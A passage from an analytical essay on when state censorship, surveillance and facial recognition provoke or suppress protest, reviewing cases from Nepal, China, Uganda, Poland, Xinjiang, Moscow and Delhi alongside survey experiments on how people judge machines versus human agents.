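The government began to give way within hours. According to a timeline by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the home minister resigned at 8 p.m., and the communications minister announced at 11:25 p.m. that the ban was over. The following morning, new protests broke out across the country despite curfews, and another minister resigned. Mobs attacked people and buildings, and Singha Durbar, the main government complex, burned. Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned the same day. International IDEA's *Nepal* (2025) reports at least 73 deaths and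 calls the unrest the country's deadliest in decades. According to Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2026), an interim government under former chief justice Sushila Karki then took office to prepare for elections in March.

The timing suggests that the shootings, more than the social media ban, brought down the government. The government lifted the ban before the second day began, yet the protests spread and became far more violent. Both International IDEA and Human Rights Watch connect the events of 9 September with the killings of the day before.

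The ban helped put thousands of angry people in front of armed police on the 8th. It turned long-standing resentment of corruption into a protest on a particular date, much as the tax did in Uganda. Without the shooting, the government might have been forced to withdraw the ban but stayed in power. This can't be tested, but Museveni stayed in power after protests over a similar restriction.

The killings are a clear case of backfire from overt violence, and all five steps, including the wavering of ministers, took place within about a day. The aftermath also fits Martin's list of methods for reducing outrage. In The Kathmandu Post's *Two days of Gen Z uprising, two versions of what happened* (2026), politicians of the old establishment dwell on the arson of 9 September, while the new government emphasizes the killings of the 8th. The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute security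 chiefs over September killings* (2026) reports that a committee found no grounds to charge senior security officials, because forensic evidence was missing and nobody could establish who had fired the fatal shots. This uncertainty over who was responsible arose from conventional policing, without the use of algorithms.

### What predicts a reaction

These cases involve two kinds of reaction, and the same features don't predict both.

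| Case | What people lost | Good substitute? | Main reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine filtering, China | Single posts and search results | Yes | Little |
| Instagram, China, 2014 | One popular platform, overnight | No | Evasion |
| VKontakte, Ukraine, 2017 | One popular platform, overnight | Yes | Less posting, little resistance |
| Social media tax, Uganda, 2018 | Free use of more than 50 apps | Hardly | Protest, and fewer users |
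| Social media ban, Nepal, 2025 | 26 platforms | Hardly | Protest |

People are most likely to evade censorship when they suddenly lose something they use every day and can't easily replace. They don't need to know or care who took it away. Protest needs an obvious censor, because people have to blame somebody. Restricting dozens of apps seems to make protest more likely, since it gives people with very different habits the same complaint. But an obvious censor is not enough, as Ukraine shows. In Uganda and Nepal, people already had serious grievances against the government, and leaders or networks were ready to organize around the new one. Five cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, particularly as researchers and journalists tend to pick cases where people reacted.

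Filtering software lets a government avoid nearly all of these features. It can delete posts that call for a march, leave the celebrity photographs alone, and tighten the limits gradually. Uganda wanted more precise tools before it introduced the tax. In 2017 its officials met a Chinese state-owned company about monitoring social media, and the government announced that it would build its own platforms, but they never appeared. Some of the blunt bans that provoke people may therefore come from governments that can't yet filter well, and such bans may become rarer as the software gets cheaper.

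Language models could make omissions harder to detect. When a search engine hides results, a curious user can compare its list with another engine's. A chatbot can write a smooth summary of China in 1989 that leaves out the killings, and a reader who doesn't already know about them won't notice that anything is missing. A refusal to answer, however, is about as obvious as a blocked page. The evidence from Instagram, VKontakte and Uganda predates the spread of chatbots, so it can't show how many users would notice censorship by a chatbot. The East German case suggests that this will depend largely on whether they have a second source.

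Even a government with excellent filters may block a whole platform in an emergency. China had the most sophisticated censorship in the world in 2014 and still blocked Instagram overnight, because pictures from Hong Kong were already spreading. Hobbs and Roberts point out that this could have been a sensible choice. The block kept some of the pictures from half of Instagram's users in China that week, but it also led millions of others to learn how to get past the firewall.

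## Whether people resent machines less than human agents

Filtering can go unnoticed, but governments often advertise their surveillance, and people can see the cameras. The case for quiet repression therefore also depends on people resenting surveillance less when they know a machine is watching them than when they know a person is. If they do, a government can be open about its surveillance and lose little support. But people may be relaxed about machines only because they don't know what the authorities do with the data. In that case, every leak or scandal would reduce support for the government.

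### A complaint about a dormitory

Xu argues in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* that the human sense of privacy evolved to react to signs that other people are present. An informer is a neighbour or colleague who pretends to be a friend and may invent accusations to settle a quarrel or earn a reward, while a server that logs web traffic does neither. Xu therefore expected digital surveillance to deter protest as well as informers do, with less damage to people's trust in each other and their approval of the authorities.

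In March 2019 Xu tested this on 539 students at two universities in northern and western China. Survey staff approached students in dining halls and on campus roads, and about half agreed to take part. The students answered on paper because an online survey about online monitoring might have made them guarded.

All the students read that their university had ordered them, without consulting them, to move from a new residence hall to one of its oldest and worst-kept dormitories at the same rent. They and their neighbours were thinking of complaining to the Ministry of Education through its online mailbox. Complaints were more likely to succeed if more students sent them, but the university might interrogate students it identified or record demerits against them.

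The story then continued in one of three ways. In the informer version, some students in the hall had agreed to report secretly on complainers in return for benefits the university promised them. In the digital version, the university could identify complainers by monitoring online activity through its own servers. In the control version, complaints were anonymous and the university didn't know who had made them.

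The main results come from 353 of the students, whom Xu asked the same questions before and after they read this part. The table shows how much each kind of surveillance changed their answers, compared with the control version.

| Question | Average answer | Informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in students in the same hall (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | −0.3 (not significant) |
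| Share of the hall expected to complain | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Own willingness to complain (1–4) | 2.3 | −0.1 (not significant) | −0.3 |

Both kinds of surveillance cut the expected number of complainants by more than a third. Xu's statistical analysis suggests that students became less willing to complain mainly because they expected fewer others to join them, and that losing trust in their neighbours mattered little. Digital monitoring therefore seems to block the fourth step of backfire, the belief that others will act, about as well as informers do. The analysis assumes that no unmeasured difference between students affected both their expectations and their willingness to complain, which random assignment can't guarantee.

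For a government worried about backfire, the approval figures matter more than the trust figures. Distrust between neighbours may help it, since people who distrust each other find it hard to organize. Students who read that their university could spy on them lowered their approval by only about 0.3 points, which could be chance. The true fall could be as large as 0.6 points, so the experiment doesn't show that digital monitoring has no effect on approval. It does show a clear difference in approval of about one point between digital monitoring and informers.

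That gap probably exaggerates the difference between machines and people. The informer version included bribery and betrayal as well as a human observer. The trust question was about students in the same hall, and readers had just learned that some of them were informers, so a drop in trust is unsurprising. The informers had also agreed to spy, while the university only had the ability to monitor its network. A fairer test would compare a program that scans messages with an officer who reads them. Informers may also offend people more than other human agents do, and Xu cites research from communist Poland in which secret police surveillance seems to have provoked protest.

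Xu chose students because they are most likely to protest, and reasoned that surveillance which deters them would deter others even more. This may be right about deterrence, but we can't infer from it that older people resent monitoring as little as students do. The students also had nothing at stake, since nobody was actually going to move them out of their rooms.

Informers did little to reduce students' own willingness to complain. Xu thinks this is because the complaint was online, so a student could hide it from the informer next door, whereas a university that monitors its network can easily catch the sender. Informers might do more to deter a street march, which needs planning among friends.

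Using a university to represent the state is more defensible than it may seem, because most Chinese universities are state bodies and several helped suppress student activists who supported workers in a 2018 labour dispute in Shenzhen. But the worst penalty in the story was an interrogation and a demerit, and people may feel differently about an automated system that could lead to prison.

Xu also looked for evidence outside the experiment. On 12 August 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and the rate of censorship on Weibo rose tenfold. Xu compared internet users who answered a large national survey shortly before the explosions with those who answered it shortly after. The later group was less confident that the law protected public criticism of the government and that petitions would not be obstructed. Trust in other people did not change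 significantly, which fits the experiment.

Approval of the government fell, however. Xu attributes this to the disaster itself, which raised questions about corruption and industrial safety. That is plausible, but the disaster might equally explain why people lost confidence in petitions. Xu replies that confidence fell further in provinces with more camera surveillance, though the difference was statistically significant only for petitions. The survey also can't show how people would have reacted to informers.

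### Less outrage at an algorithm

Malice may explain much of what people dislike about informers. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues examined the role of motives in hiring discrimination in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Most participants in their eight studies were Americans recruited online. In the typical version, they read about a technology company that hired almost none of its many female applicants because the initial screening rated women lower. Some read that a human resources specialist did the screening, and others that an algorithm did.

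In the second study, which had about 800 participants, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 out of 100 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. Participants also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59 versus 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. Bigman and colleagues call the gap the "algorithmic outrage deficit". They found it again for discrimination by race and by age, and in a British sample of about 1,500 people, but the size of the gap varied a lot.

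People also blamed the company less when an algorithm had made the decisions. In the last study, men rated the company's legal liability for intentional discrimination at an average of 67 out of 100 when a specialist had screened the applications and 49 when an algorithm had. Companies also received less credit for treating women well if an algorithm had made the choices. If people react to police software the same way, the second and third steps of backfire would be weaker, because the act would seem less unjust and the institution less guilty.

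Several of the studies give reasons to doubt that people would resent machines less. In the third, participants first learned only how a company screened applications, and they were angrier at a company that used an algorithm than at one that did not (24 out of 100 against 11), because many people dislike machines making such decisions. Once they learned about the discrimination, outrage rose less at the company with the algorithm but still ended up slightly higher (65 against 60, a difference small enough to be chance). So although people were less outraged by the act when an algorithm was responsible, they were no less angry with the institution behind it.

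The sixth study may be the most relevant to repression. It added information about the algorithm's programmers and measured outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who or what discriminated | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for sexism | 5.83 |
| An algorithm with no information about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women equally | 4.96 |

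When a company was known to be sexist, its algorithm caused as much outrage as a human specialist. People evidently don't see software as innocent when they know its makers are hostile. Those who already distrust the police will probably distrust police software too, while those who think the police mainly catch criminals may give it the benefit of the doubt.

Perceived prejudice is not the whole explanation either. In the seventh study, Bigman and colleagues described one algorithm as having humanlike tastes and opinions and another as just a calculating tool. Participants thought the humanlike one was more prejudiced but were no more outraged by it.

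Nearly all the participants were judging discrimination against somebody else. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, but the difference was only borderline among women, the group being discriminated against. Bigman and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds for repression, bystanders would excuse automated repression more readily than its victims would, which would help governments because backfire depends on bystanders.

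### Monitoring and physical harm

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, compared reactions to people and machines across a much wider range of situations. Nearly 6,000 Americans read scenarios in which the same action was taken by either a person or a machine, and no reader saw both versions. Like Bigman and colleagues, they found that people judge humans more harshly for unfairness. But in scenarios about biased hiring and admissions, the difference in moral judgement was small, even though people attributed much less intention to the machines.

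People judged the machine more harshly than the human in scenarios involving physical harm. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge machines mainly by the harm they cause, and judge humans by their intentions as well. People therefore readily forgive a human driver for an accident, but not a self-driving car. When an act looks deliberate, they are more inclined to excuse the machine than the human.

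This is a problem for the idea that riot robots would give protesters fewer powerful symbols than riot police. If a robot breaks a bystander's arm by mistake, people may well be angrier than if a frightened officer had done it. But when a government sends robots to attack a crowd, the injuries are deliberate, and people could blame whoever gave the order instead of the machines. The scenarios were hypothetical and did not cover ordered attacks.

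Monitoring usually injures no one, so people have less to hold against the machine, but Hidalgo and colleagues found no general preference for machines as observers. Their respondents preferred people to facial recognition for checking pupils' attendance and attention in class, and for checking student travel cards on public transport. They were mostly indifferent about security in a shopping centre, though they thought the machine invaded privacy more. They mildly preferred the cameras to security officers only at an airport.

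The closest match to Xu's experiment was a plan to score citizens and use the scores in decisions about credit, university places and government jobs. In one version the scores came from a hotline for anonymous reports on other people, and in the other from AI and big data. Respondents rejected both, but rejected the hotline more strongly. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that this may be because a hotline lets people take revenge on rivals, because many people disapprove of telling on others, or because people fear human observers more when those observers have the state's power behind them.

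Human malice fits the evidence better than state power as an explanation of when people prefer machines. People seem to prefer a machine to an informer with a grudge, but they show no such consistent preference when the human is an ordinary guard or inspector. The airport and the hotline both involve state power, but so does public transport in many places, and there people preferred a human inspector.

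### When people learn what the data is for

Surveys have found wide support in China for surveillance cameras, facial recognition and the Social Credit System, a national programme that gathers data on people's conduct. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) suspected that much of this support came from ignorance. In an experiment in three Chinese regions, they told some participants that the Social Credit System could be used for repression, and support for it fell significantly. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025) summarizes several such experiments, including this one, and adds a larger one.

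Guo and Kostka surveyed 4,507 people in mainland China online in the summer of 2023. Everyone read about the daily life of a character called Xiao Zhang, who discovered some form of digital control in eight of the story's nine versions. In one, the authorities were recording Xiao Zhang's own payments, journeys and chats. In another, street cameras captured everybody's movements. Others described censorship, either of Xiao Zhang's posts or of websites that anyone might visit. Participants then rated how they would feel and what they would think in Xiao Zhang's position, and gave their opinion of the government's real digital policies.

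In the story, surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang personally lowered support about twice as much as surveillance of everyone did. Its effect on opinions of real policies was less than half as large as in the story, and surveillance of everyone had no statistically significant effect on those opinions. To explain the gap, Guo and Kostka suggest that participants may have hidden their views about real policies, which is called preference falsification, or found ways to justify a system they have to live with. Their sample also contained too many educated city dwellers to represent the whole country.

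The discoveries reduced participants' happiness and sense of security more than they increased their anger. All eight versions significantly reduced positive feelings, but only three significantly increased negative ones, and all three involved surveillance aimed at Xiao Zhang. Helplessness was among the negative feelings that rose most. Research that Guo and Kostka cite suggests that anger moves people toward protest, while dispiriting emotions such as fear and sadness keep them away. Losing a sense of security may lower support for a policy without producing anything like a moral shock.

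Guo and Kostka also interviewed 64 people in ten Chinese cities. Several hardly noticed street cameras or didn't mind them, and one said that "only criminals will mind." But another, who believed that WeChat was monitoring private conversations, was disgusted. These interviewees all knew that the state was watching in some form, but their reactions seem to have depended on whether they thought it was watching them in particular.

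Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, separated the kind of surveillance from what people know about its purpose. In the spring of 2023 they surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, mostly under 40. Everyone first read that digital technology helps catch criminals and control the pandemic. One group also read that the state used it to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities. Another read that the state used it to suppress dissent, with examples such as health codes that stopped people in Henan from withdrawing their savings. A third group read both passages, and a control group read neither. Participants then rated four measures from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

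| Measure | Average support | Fall after reading both passages |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | About 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential compounds | About 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking a phone's location | About 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases on a phone | About 2.2 | 12.6% |

Information about the state's purposes lowered support for every measure, and the passage about repression generally had a larger effect than the one about data collection. The kind of surveillance made a much bigger difference. Support for cameras in public places was more than a point higher than support for analysing what people do on their phones, while the passages lowered support by at most about 0.3 points. Cameras remained popular even among people who had just read how the state abused them. On average, people opposed the analysis of phone data, although everyone had read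 about the benefits of surveillance.

Chen and Zhan based the passages on state media reports, and many participants had probably already heard about the bank customers in Henan. The experiment only reminded them of what they knew, and people who didn't know might react more strongly. Some participants may also have been afraid to answer honestly, but the results did not change when Chen and Zhan accounted for how often each person skipped sensitive questions.

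Communist Party members supported cameras slightly less than other people, and they reacted more strongly when they read about repression. Chen and Zhan suggest that members understand the systems better and may worry about exposing their own sensitive activities. This matters because a regime depends on such people at the fifth step of backfire, when officials and members of the elite waver. But lower support for cameras doesn't show that members would refuse orders.

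The study measured opinions, despite the word "resistance" in its title. Chen and Zhan note that people's objections may turn into resigned acceptance over time.

### Objecting less or knowing less

Ignorance can't explain Xu's result. Both groups of students knew exactly what the university could do and why, yet those who read about digital monitoring disapproved much less than those who read about informers. So some of the difference is real, at least when the alternative is bribed informers. The American scenarios suggest that most of it would disappear if the alternative were a uniformed guard. A government that replaces informers with software therefore probably avoids some resentment, but it may avoid much less by replacing ordinary police with cameras.

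People also know less about machines than about human agents, and the experiments in China show that this raises support for surveillance. The effect is modest for street cameras, which people still accept once they know more, and larger for phones. Knowing how the technology works doesn't seem to have the same effect as knowing what the authorities are doing. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, workers at Norwegian technology companies who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by a biased algorithm. Opponents of a regime would probably achieve more by publicizing the use of phone data against a named person than by explaining how the software works.

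A government can limit the backlash by targeting few people, since surveillance seems to disturb people most when they feel targeted. But false positives make people who had ignored surveillance feel targeted too.

None of these experiments compares a program with an officer doing the same job in China, with participants fully informed about both. That comparison would show whether the machine itself makes a difference. The experiments also measured opinions and stated intentions, and few people act only because their approval has dropped.

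For a government deciding whether to keep its surveillance secret, the most useful comparison is between the support it loses through publicity and the complaints it deters. In Chen and Zhan's survey, people who read about the state's purposes lowered their support by between 4% and 13%. In Xu's, students who knew about the monitoring expected about 36% fewer of their neighbours to complain. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different people different questions, but if the figures are even approximately right, they support the view that a regime gains more than it loses by publicizing its surveillance.

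## Whether surveillance and pre-emptive arrests prevent protest

The students in Xu's experiment estimated how many neighbours would complain about an imaginary dormitory. Whether surveillance prevents actual protests is much harder to measure. Prevented protests leave no record, so a quiet city might have effective surveillance or just contented residents. Police also buy the most equipment where they expect trouble, so the most closely watched places can appear to be the most rebellious.

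### Three uses of the same cameras

Police use software against protest in at least three ways, and evidence that one of them works says little about the others.

Police can recognize people they already know by comparing faces, phones or number plates with a list. Chinese police did this for decades without computers, confining well-known dissidents to their homes or taking them on forced holidays before the anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown. Software extends the method to thousands of little-known people and can alert police as one of them walks through a ticket barrier, but it can't stop a person who isn't on the list.

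Authorities can use footage or phone data to identify people after a protest, as the Beijing police did after the White Paper vigil. This comes too late to stop that protest, but it may make people afraid to attend the next one. Mass protests used to offer some safety in numbers, and *The changing face of protest* (Loucaides) describes how facial recognition is removing that safety in Russia, India and Iran. Feldstein counts 78 countries where government agencies now use public facial recognition.

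Governments can also try to predict who will protest, including people who have never done so. Only prediction could stop a movement of first-time protesters in advance, but it produces the most false positives.

### Using the weather to measure prevention

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt so far to measure prevention. It combines data on 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, extracted automatically from news articles, with data on nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of those contracts, police and other security agencies hired companies that make facial-recognition software. One municipal police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

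The study first shows that after a quarter of unusually high unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings), the police there bought more facial recognition software the next quarter. Because unrest leads to these purchases, simply comparing places with and without the software would be misleading, and could even suggest that facial recognition causes unrest.

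Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem:

1. Unrest often breaks out in several parts of China on the same day. On such days, local conditions such as thunder, rain and visibility help determine whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture.
2. Using 18 weather measurements and a record of whether there was unrest elsewhere that day, a statistical procedure estimated how favourable each quarter's weather had been to unrest in each prefecture.
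3. Beraja and colleagues then checked whether equally favourable weather produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. The police can't choose the weather, so if it did, the software is a likely reason.

Favourable weather increased protest less in prefectures that had bought more facial recognition software. An increase in past purchases of one standard deviation, a common measure of variation, cut the weather's effect by a quarter. A similar increase in software and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks, so the result does not simply reflect richer or better-run cities buying more technology.

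The estimated reduction of a quarter applies to the effect of favourable weather on unrest, not to unrest overall. In average weather, a standard deviation more facial recognition went with only about 6% fewer events, and this difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero once the study accounted for income, population and government revenue. The software seems to have reduced unrest when the weather favoured it, without making ordinary periods much calmer. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so the figure for average weather may understate its effect. The estimate of a quarter is also imprecise. With all the controls included, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

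Only about a quarter of the events were protests. The others were public demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The results were similar for all three types of event. The study can't show how the software had its effect, since the police might have detained people in advance, tracked them after an earlier protest or frightened them into staying at home.

Protest counts drawn from news reports may also miss protests that the authorities censored. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that their counts closely match those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. They also found the same pattern for more and less sensitive kinds of event. These are good answers, but they don't rule out that a police force that buys facial recognition may also get better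 at keeping protests out of the news. Titova and colleagues' model of concealment predicts that this would look like peace.

The data end in 2020. By the time of the White Paper protests two years later, China had far more of this technology. Those protests don't contradict the finding, because most of the unrest in the data was local, and software that helps police contain a dispute in one city may be of little use against a grievance the whole country shares. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

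The study also found that police forces that bought the software hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the recruits they did hire worked at desks. This matters for defection because fewer officers then face protesters in person, though the police still need people to make arrests.

### Agents with red armbands

In China, much of the surveillance still depends on people. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo 2024, Social Science Research Council) describes the neighbourhood agents whom local governments recruit to patrol in red armbands or vests. They visit people the authorities regard as a threat to stability, such as former prisoners and past protesters, and record who moves in and out. They are not formal government employees, and their pay depends on results. In many neighbourhoods, an agent starts each month with ten points, loses one for neglecting a routine duty such as a visit,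 and loses two to five for letting residents' complaints turn into collective action.

Guo found fewer protests where there were more agents and where there were more cameras. Complaints were also less likely to grow into unrest where there were more agents, but the number of cameras made no difference to this. An agent who knows the neighbourhood can find out who is angry and why, promise one resident that somebody will look into the problem, and warn another about the consequences of continuing. A camera can't do any of this, and it shows a protest only once people have gathered.

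This evidence is weaker than the weather study because the essay reports no effect sizes, and the places where governments send more agents may differ in other ways. Both studies found that cameras don't achieve much by themselves. In Beraja and colleagues' data, cameras helped when police also had facial recognition software. Guo counted all cameras together, whether or not they were connected to such software.

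Some of the agents' work is solving problems rather than repression. If an agent gets a broken sewer fixed, the residents have less to protest about. But the penalty system also rewards agents who bully people into dropping their complaints, and Guo can't say how much of the effect comes from each. A government that replaced its agents with software would keep the monitoring but lose the people who can settle disputes.

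### Secret police in communist Poland

The Polish research that Xu cites suggests that human surveillance can also increase protest. That evidence has become less convincing since Xu cited it, because *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2024) corrected errors in the original study.

Hager and Krakowski studied 297 towns and villages in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of southern Poland. They used declassified files to count the secret police officers in each place and compared the counts with 276 strikes linked to the trade union Solidarity between 1980 and 1986. Places with more officers had more strikes, and the relationship held when they compared each place with itself over time. Places with more officers also had less sabotage, which they measured by how little people accomplished on "voluntary" working Saturdays that were compulsory in practice.

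Hager and Krakowski proposed two reasons for the extra strikes. One was anger, which dominated the 62 dissident testimonies they collected. The other was suspicion: because informers were everywhere, people needed to prove that they were not informers, and open protest was the most convincing proof. One dissident answered rumours of being an informer by going on a public hunger strike. Hager and Krakowski explained the drop in sabotage by saying that dissident groups discouraged it to avoid giving the regime an excuse for violence. The dates fit this explanation poorly, since the sabotage figures are for 1975–79 and Solidarity was founded in 1980, though they also report that protest data from the 1970s support their main finding.

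If towns with more officers had more strikes, the reason could be that the regime sent officers where it expected strikes. Hager and Krakowski used the Catholic clergy to test whether the officers caused strikes. In the 1950s the secret police had pressured some priests into spying and recruiting informers. The Church assigned priests to parishes without knowing which of them would give in, so whether a town had a compromised priest was close to chance. If towns with a compromised priest later had more officers and more strikes, the officers were probably a cause.

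Hager and Krakowski had included control variables, such as a town's wealth, in only one of this calculation's two stages. The table shows the estimated effect of one more officer, in standard deviations.

| Version of the calculation | Protests | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| No control variables | +0.18 | −0.16 |
| Controls in one stage, as first published | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| Controls in both stages, as corrected | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.17 |

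The sabotage result held up after the correction, but the estimated effect on protest shrank by three-quarters and could be due to chance. Hager and Krakowski note that the corrected calculation covers only 216 places, too few to detect a modest effect. Its margin of error runs from a small decrease in protest to an increase almost as large as their original estimate.

The correction does not affect the comparison of each place with itself over time, or the testimonies, but neither can rule out that strikes attracted officers. Poland is therefore weak evidence that surveillance provokes protest. It is better evidence that surveillance can fail to prevent protest, since about a quarter of Upper Silesia's population belonged to Solidarity in 1981, after more than three decades of informers.

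Even if the original finding were right, it might not apply to software. Automated surveillance would remove one of the two reasons that Hager and Krakowski gave, which was people's need to prove to their neighbours that they weren't informers. The other reason, anger, could remain, though the experiments in China suggest that monitoring software causes less of it than informers do.

### Xinjiang

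The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the Xinjiang region of north-western China, is the best-documented attempt to predict who will be a threat. It is aimed mainly at Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch took apart a mobile app connected to it in 2019, and leaked documents show what officials did with the results. The process has four steps:

1. Checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and officials visiting people's homes supply data about residents.
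2. The platform flags behaviour it treats as suspicious, such as using a VPN or WhatsApp, using an unusual amount of electricity, or no longer using a smartphone.
3. The app sends names to local officials, who visit and question the people concerned.
4. Officials decide whether to leave each person alone, keep watching, or detain them.

According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. Human Rights Watch later examined a list of more than 2,000 detainees from the region's Aksu prefecture, most of whom the platform had flagged for lawful behaviour.

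Detainees spent months or years in the camps, and many have described torture. Foreign governments imposed sanctions and restricted imports, but no mass protest followed inside Xinjiang, and the rest of China showed little public sympathy. Censorship kept most people from learning about the camps. Those who did learn of them heard that they provided job training and prevented terrorism, which recent attacks on civilians made easier to believe. Guo's research suggests another reason for the lack of sympathy. Many of the Chinese people Guo surveyed, who mostly lived outside minority regions, did not see surveillance as a threat to themselves and rarely came across cases involving anyone like them.

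Anastasopoulos and Lian expect wrongly flagged people to become opponents. In Xinjiang, such people had no way to protest, because the police had locked up so many potential protesters and were watching the rest. It would be wrong to credit the platform's predictions with preventing protest, because Xinjiang also had checkpoints on ordinary streets, and the authorities interned perhaps a million people. Detention on that scale would stop most protests even if officials picked the names at random.

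### The Moscow metro

Moscow's police have mostly used software to recognize people they already know. Cameras at metro ticket barriers compare passengers' faces with a watchlist and alert officers in the station. Past protesters and some journalists have said that officers stopped them on the way in, told them the system had flagged them and took them to a police station. The police typically questioned them, made them sign a warning against joining illegal protests and released them after a few hours. On 12 June 2022, a national holiday when the police apparently expected protests against the invasion of Ukraine, they stopped dozens of people this way.

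These detentions were close to the ideal form of pre-emptive arrest for a government because they caused little public reaction in Russia. The police did not have to beat anyone in front of a crowd, the detainees were usually home by evening, and even a sympathetic journalist would struggle to make a lasting story out of three hours in a police station.

Russian police also identify protesters after a protest. In 2019, Nikolai Glukhin rode the metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of an imprisoned activist. The police found images online and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for holding a solo demonstration without notifying the authorities. According to Zalnieriute (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his conviction, and the use of facial recognition to obtain it, had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. By then, Russia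 had left the European human rights system and could ignore the ruling. After a rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in April 2021, Moscow police detained few people on the night but went to participants' homes over the following days.

Large street protests have been rare in Moscow since the spring of 2022, but the cameras are not the only reason. Police made thousands of ordinary arrests in the first weeks of the war, critics of the army faced years in prison under new laws, and many of the people most likely to protest went abroad. The metro detentions probably worked partly because people knew the government could punish them much more severely.

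### Delhi, 2026

In India, software did not prevent a movement that was already large. In May 2026, the authorities cancelled the results of the national medical school entrance exam, which millions had taken, because someone had leaked the paper. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of students gathered in June at Jantar Mantar, Delhi's traditional protest site, to demand the education minister's resignation. They rallied around the Cockroach Janta Party, which had begun as an online joke after the chief justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches.

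The police watched the protesters with AI-enabled street cameras, a tower, drones and hired photographers. A van with eight cameras matched faces against police databases in real time. The police also put four facial-recognition units at the main entrances and exits, according to *Facial recognition units deployed at CJP protest site* (Mehrotra, 2026).

William Tharien, a 19-year-old who had taken the exam and regularly attended the protests, told Inzamam and Kar that he always felt watched and that police at metro stations made sure the students saw them. He also said he had seen officers at a station detain students they recognized from footage by details such as their bags or style of mask. If he was right, officers had probably studied the footage themselves, since face-matching software doesn't look for bags. Delhi police may have used a cruder method than Moscow police to stop people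 on the way to a protest.

The police gave the Supreme Court a different account, according to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said that their software did not create profiles of peaceful protesters and only recognized people with criminal records. It had identified 2,873 such people between 20 and 26 July, 92 of whom were linked to more than ten cases each. But the police also said that the database included people accused of serious offences, so a "criminal record" here doesn't require a conviction. If the police bring serious charges against protesters, the system will gradually come to recognize them too.

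The list also contained mistakes. Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reported that at least 25 of the 2,873 people on it had been in jail at the time. That is under 1%, but the real number of mistakes is almost certainly well above 25, because jail is one of the few alibis that anyone can check from records. If, for illustration, 5% of the people in the database were in jail that week and mistaken matches fell on names at random, 25 such matches would imply about 500 mistakes, or 17% of the list. A few of the 25 could instead be errors in the jail records.

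Many of the people on the list faced more than a few hours at a police station. Open Magazine's *Delhi Police identifies 2,873 people with criminal records at student protest sites* reported that the police were investigating their role in violence at the protests. On 1 September, at the request of the national government and several state governments, the Supreme Court ended the criminal cases against students who had protested between 20 and 25 July. IANS's *SC quashes FIRs over July 20-25 student protests across country* (2026) quotes the judges as citing the "future prospects" of the young protesters. But the court allowed the government to proceed against the 2,873.

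In Martin's terms, the list was useful for devaluing the protesters. Any crowd of tens of thousands will include some people with police records. Facial recognition let the police give a number, where before they could only allege that criminals had infiltrated a protest. The list's mistakes hurt the police less than they might have, because the people who could prove they were wrongly listed were, according to Outlook India, in jail for crimes such as rape and murder, and the public was unlikely to see them as martyrs.

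People did object to the surveillance. The Cockroach Janta Party accused the police of "live-scanning peaceful protesters". Because India has no law on the practice, an opposition legislator asked the Supreme Court to stop it until parliament passed one. His petition says that the police had not assessed the effects on privacy and had previously presented the technology as a way to trace missing people and identify the dead, according to The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026). In August the court agreed to examine whether the surveillance was legal, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to examine legality of facial recognition, biometric surveillance at Jantar Mantar* (2026).

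These objections mostly came from people who already opposed the police's conduct. The students had begun protesting because of the exam leak. The police also used tear gas, pellet guns, electric shock devices and long bamboo sticks against them. The protests continued for weeks, and the violence was worst during a march on parliament on 20 July. The party called off its next march only after the court had ended the cases against the students. Surveillance may have kept some people away, but protesters still gathered at Jantar Mantar, and the effect of surveillance can't be separated from that of the violence.

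### Budapest Pride

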